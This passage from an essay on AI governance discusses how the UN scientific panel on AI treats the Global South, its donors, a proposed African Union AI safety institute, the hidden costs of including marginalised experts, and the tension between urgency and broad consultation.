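Critics of Western dominance have most reason to welcome the panel's treatment of unequal exposure to AI's dangers. The panel finds that the Global South is "disproportionately exposed" because it depends on foreign software, has less capacity to limit damage, and appears less often in the data AI systems rely on. It reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also acknowledges that the research it draws on about AI and the economy comes mainly from rich countries, large firms and formal employment, so policies based on that research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

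Evidence from elsewhere can include benefits as well as harms, and a panel that looked to Africa only for harms would miss the benefits. The UN panel describes health workers in Rwanda who responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya in which similar support in English improved results.

The panel can do little to fill the gaps it describes, though, because the Assembly asked it to summarise existing research. If nobody has studied how automated welfare decisions affect people in Malawi, the panel can note the gap but has no mandate to commission a study. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, supported its work with money or services. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel published neither the amounts nor any conditions, and they call it awkward that rich donors pay for a body that warns about concentrated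 power. They want pooled funding and a published declaration of each member's interests. Fudan University is more hopeful about the same list of donors. It argues that rich countries have a duty to pay, provided that their money builds shared capacity and doesn't just advance their own agenda.

The panel has promised structured consultations, and its co-chairs hear governments' views at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but neither arrangement requires it to answer objections in writing. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and publishing replies to critics alongside it would take very little extra work.

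### Orembo's African institute

Orembo wants to produce the missing evidence through a regional safety institute run by the African Union. She argues that Africa's 54 countries differ too much in staff, infrastructure and regulation for each to set up its own, but that they could pool their specialists and build on existing agreements, such as the Union's Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy. Civil society groups would take part because they often come across harm before it appears in official records. She wants the findings to shape international safety tests and future scientific assessments.

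This is the most practical proposal in the dispute, and parts of it would be cheap. The researchers who found that Google Translate had turned antibiotics into insecticide rated 500 sentences for each language. Rating as many in each of 30 African languages would take 15,000 sentences, a modest project for a continent. The United Nations panel also suggests that regional institutes could help. Because safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, an African institute could find flaws that matter everywhere.

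Access to unreleased models would be harder to get, because it depends on voluntary agreements and the companies might see little reason to sign another. But anyone can download and test an "open-weight" model without permission, because its developer has published its trained parameters. The institute could start with those models and the systems that African banks, hospitals and ministries already use, and then approach the companies with its results.

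Orembo does not say what the institute would cost, who would pay or how the African Union would share control. If a few of the largest countries supplied most of the staff, their concerns could be treated as everyone's, and a fisherman in Mauritania might be no better represented than he was in Geneva. The institute's founders should give it a mandate to assess loss of control over AI, so that outsiders don't treat it as an authority only on local harms.

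### What inclusion costs

Inclusion often burdens the people it should help. In *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), the philosopher Nora Berenstain describes how privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is unpaid, often unrecognised and emotionally draining. People who do it may be disbelieved, yet refusing makes them look unhelpful. In the AI dispute, a Kenyan researcher might receive a dozen invitations a year to explain how Africans see the technology. If each takes two days, she loses 24 working days that a colleague in California can spend on research that counts towards promotion.

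Organisers can reduce this burden by paying her, reading her published work before they ask, and accepting a refusal without holding it against her. Some of the burden would remain, because only people who know a place well can describe it. That is also a reason to hire them as researchers instead of interviewing them.

Emmalon Davis warns in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2016) that a speaker invited for her background may also be treated as a spokesperson for her whole group. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, so if someone asks Orji for the Nigerian position, she can reply that she speaks only for herself. But members' names still appear under their countries, and readers may take them for national representatives. The best protection is to invite several people from the same country who disagree with one another, and to ask them about how AI models behave as well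 as about life at home.

People who think catastrophe may be near worry most about delay. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, AI systems could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the end of a year's consultation. A panel that waited to hear from everyone might produce a thorough report on systems that were no longer in use.

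Urgency doesn't justify leaving people out altogether. How soon a catastrophe might come is itself disputed, so an assessor who excludes skeptics because there is no time to hear them has already decided that point against them. Delay also harms people whom current AI systems are hurting, so both sides can argue against it. The UN panel's timetable suggests a workable compromise, since the panel issued a preliminary text within months and can publish shorter briefs as the technology changes. An assessor with little time can publish on schedule, name the people who haven't yet been heard, and set a date to hear them.
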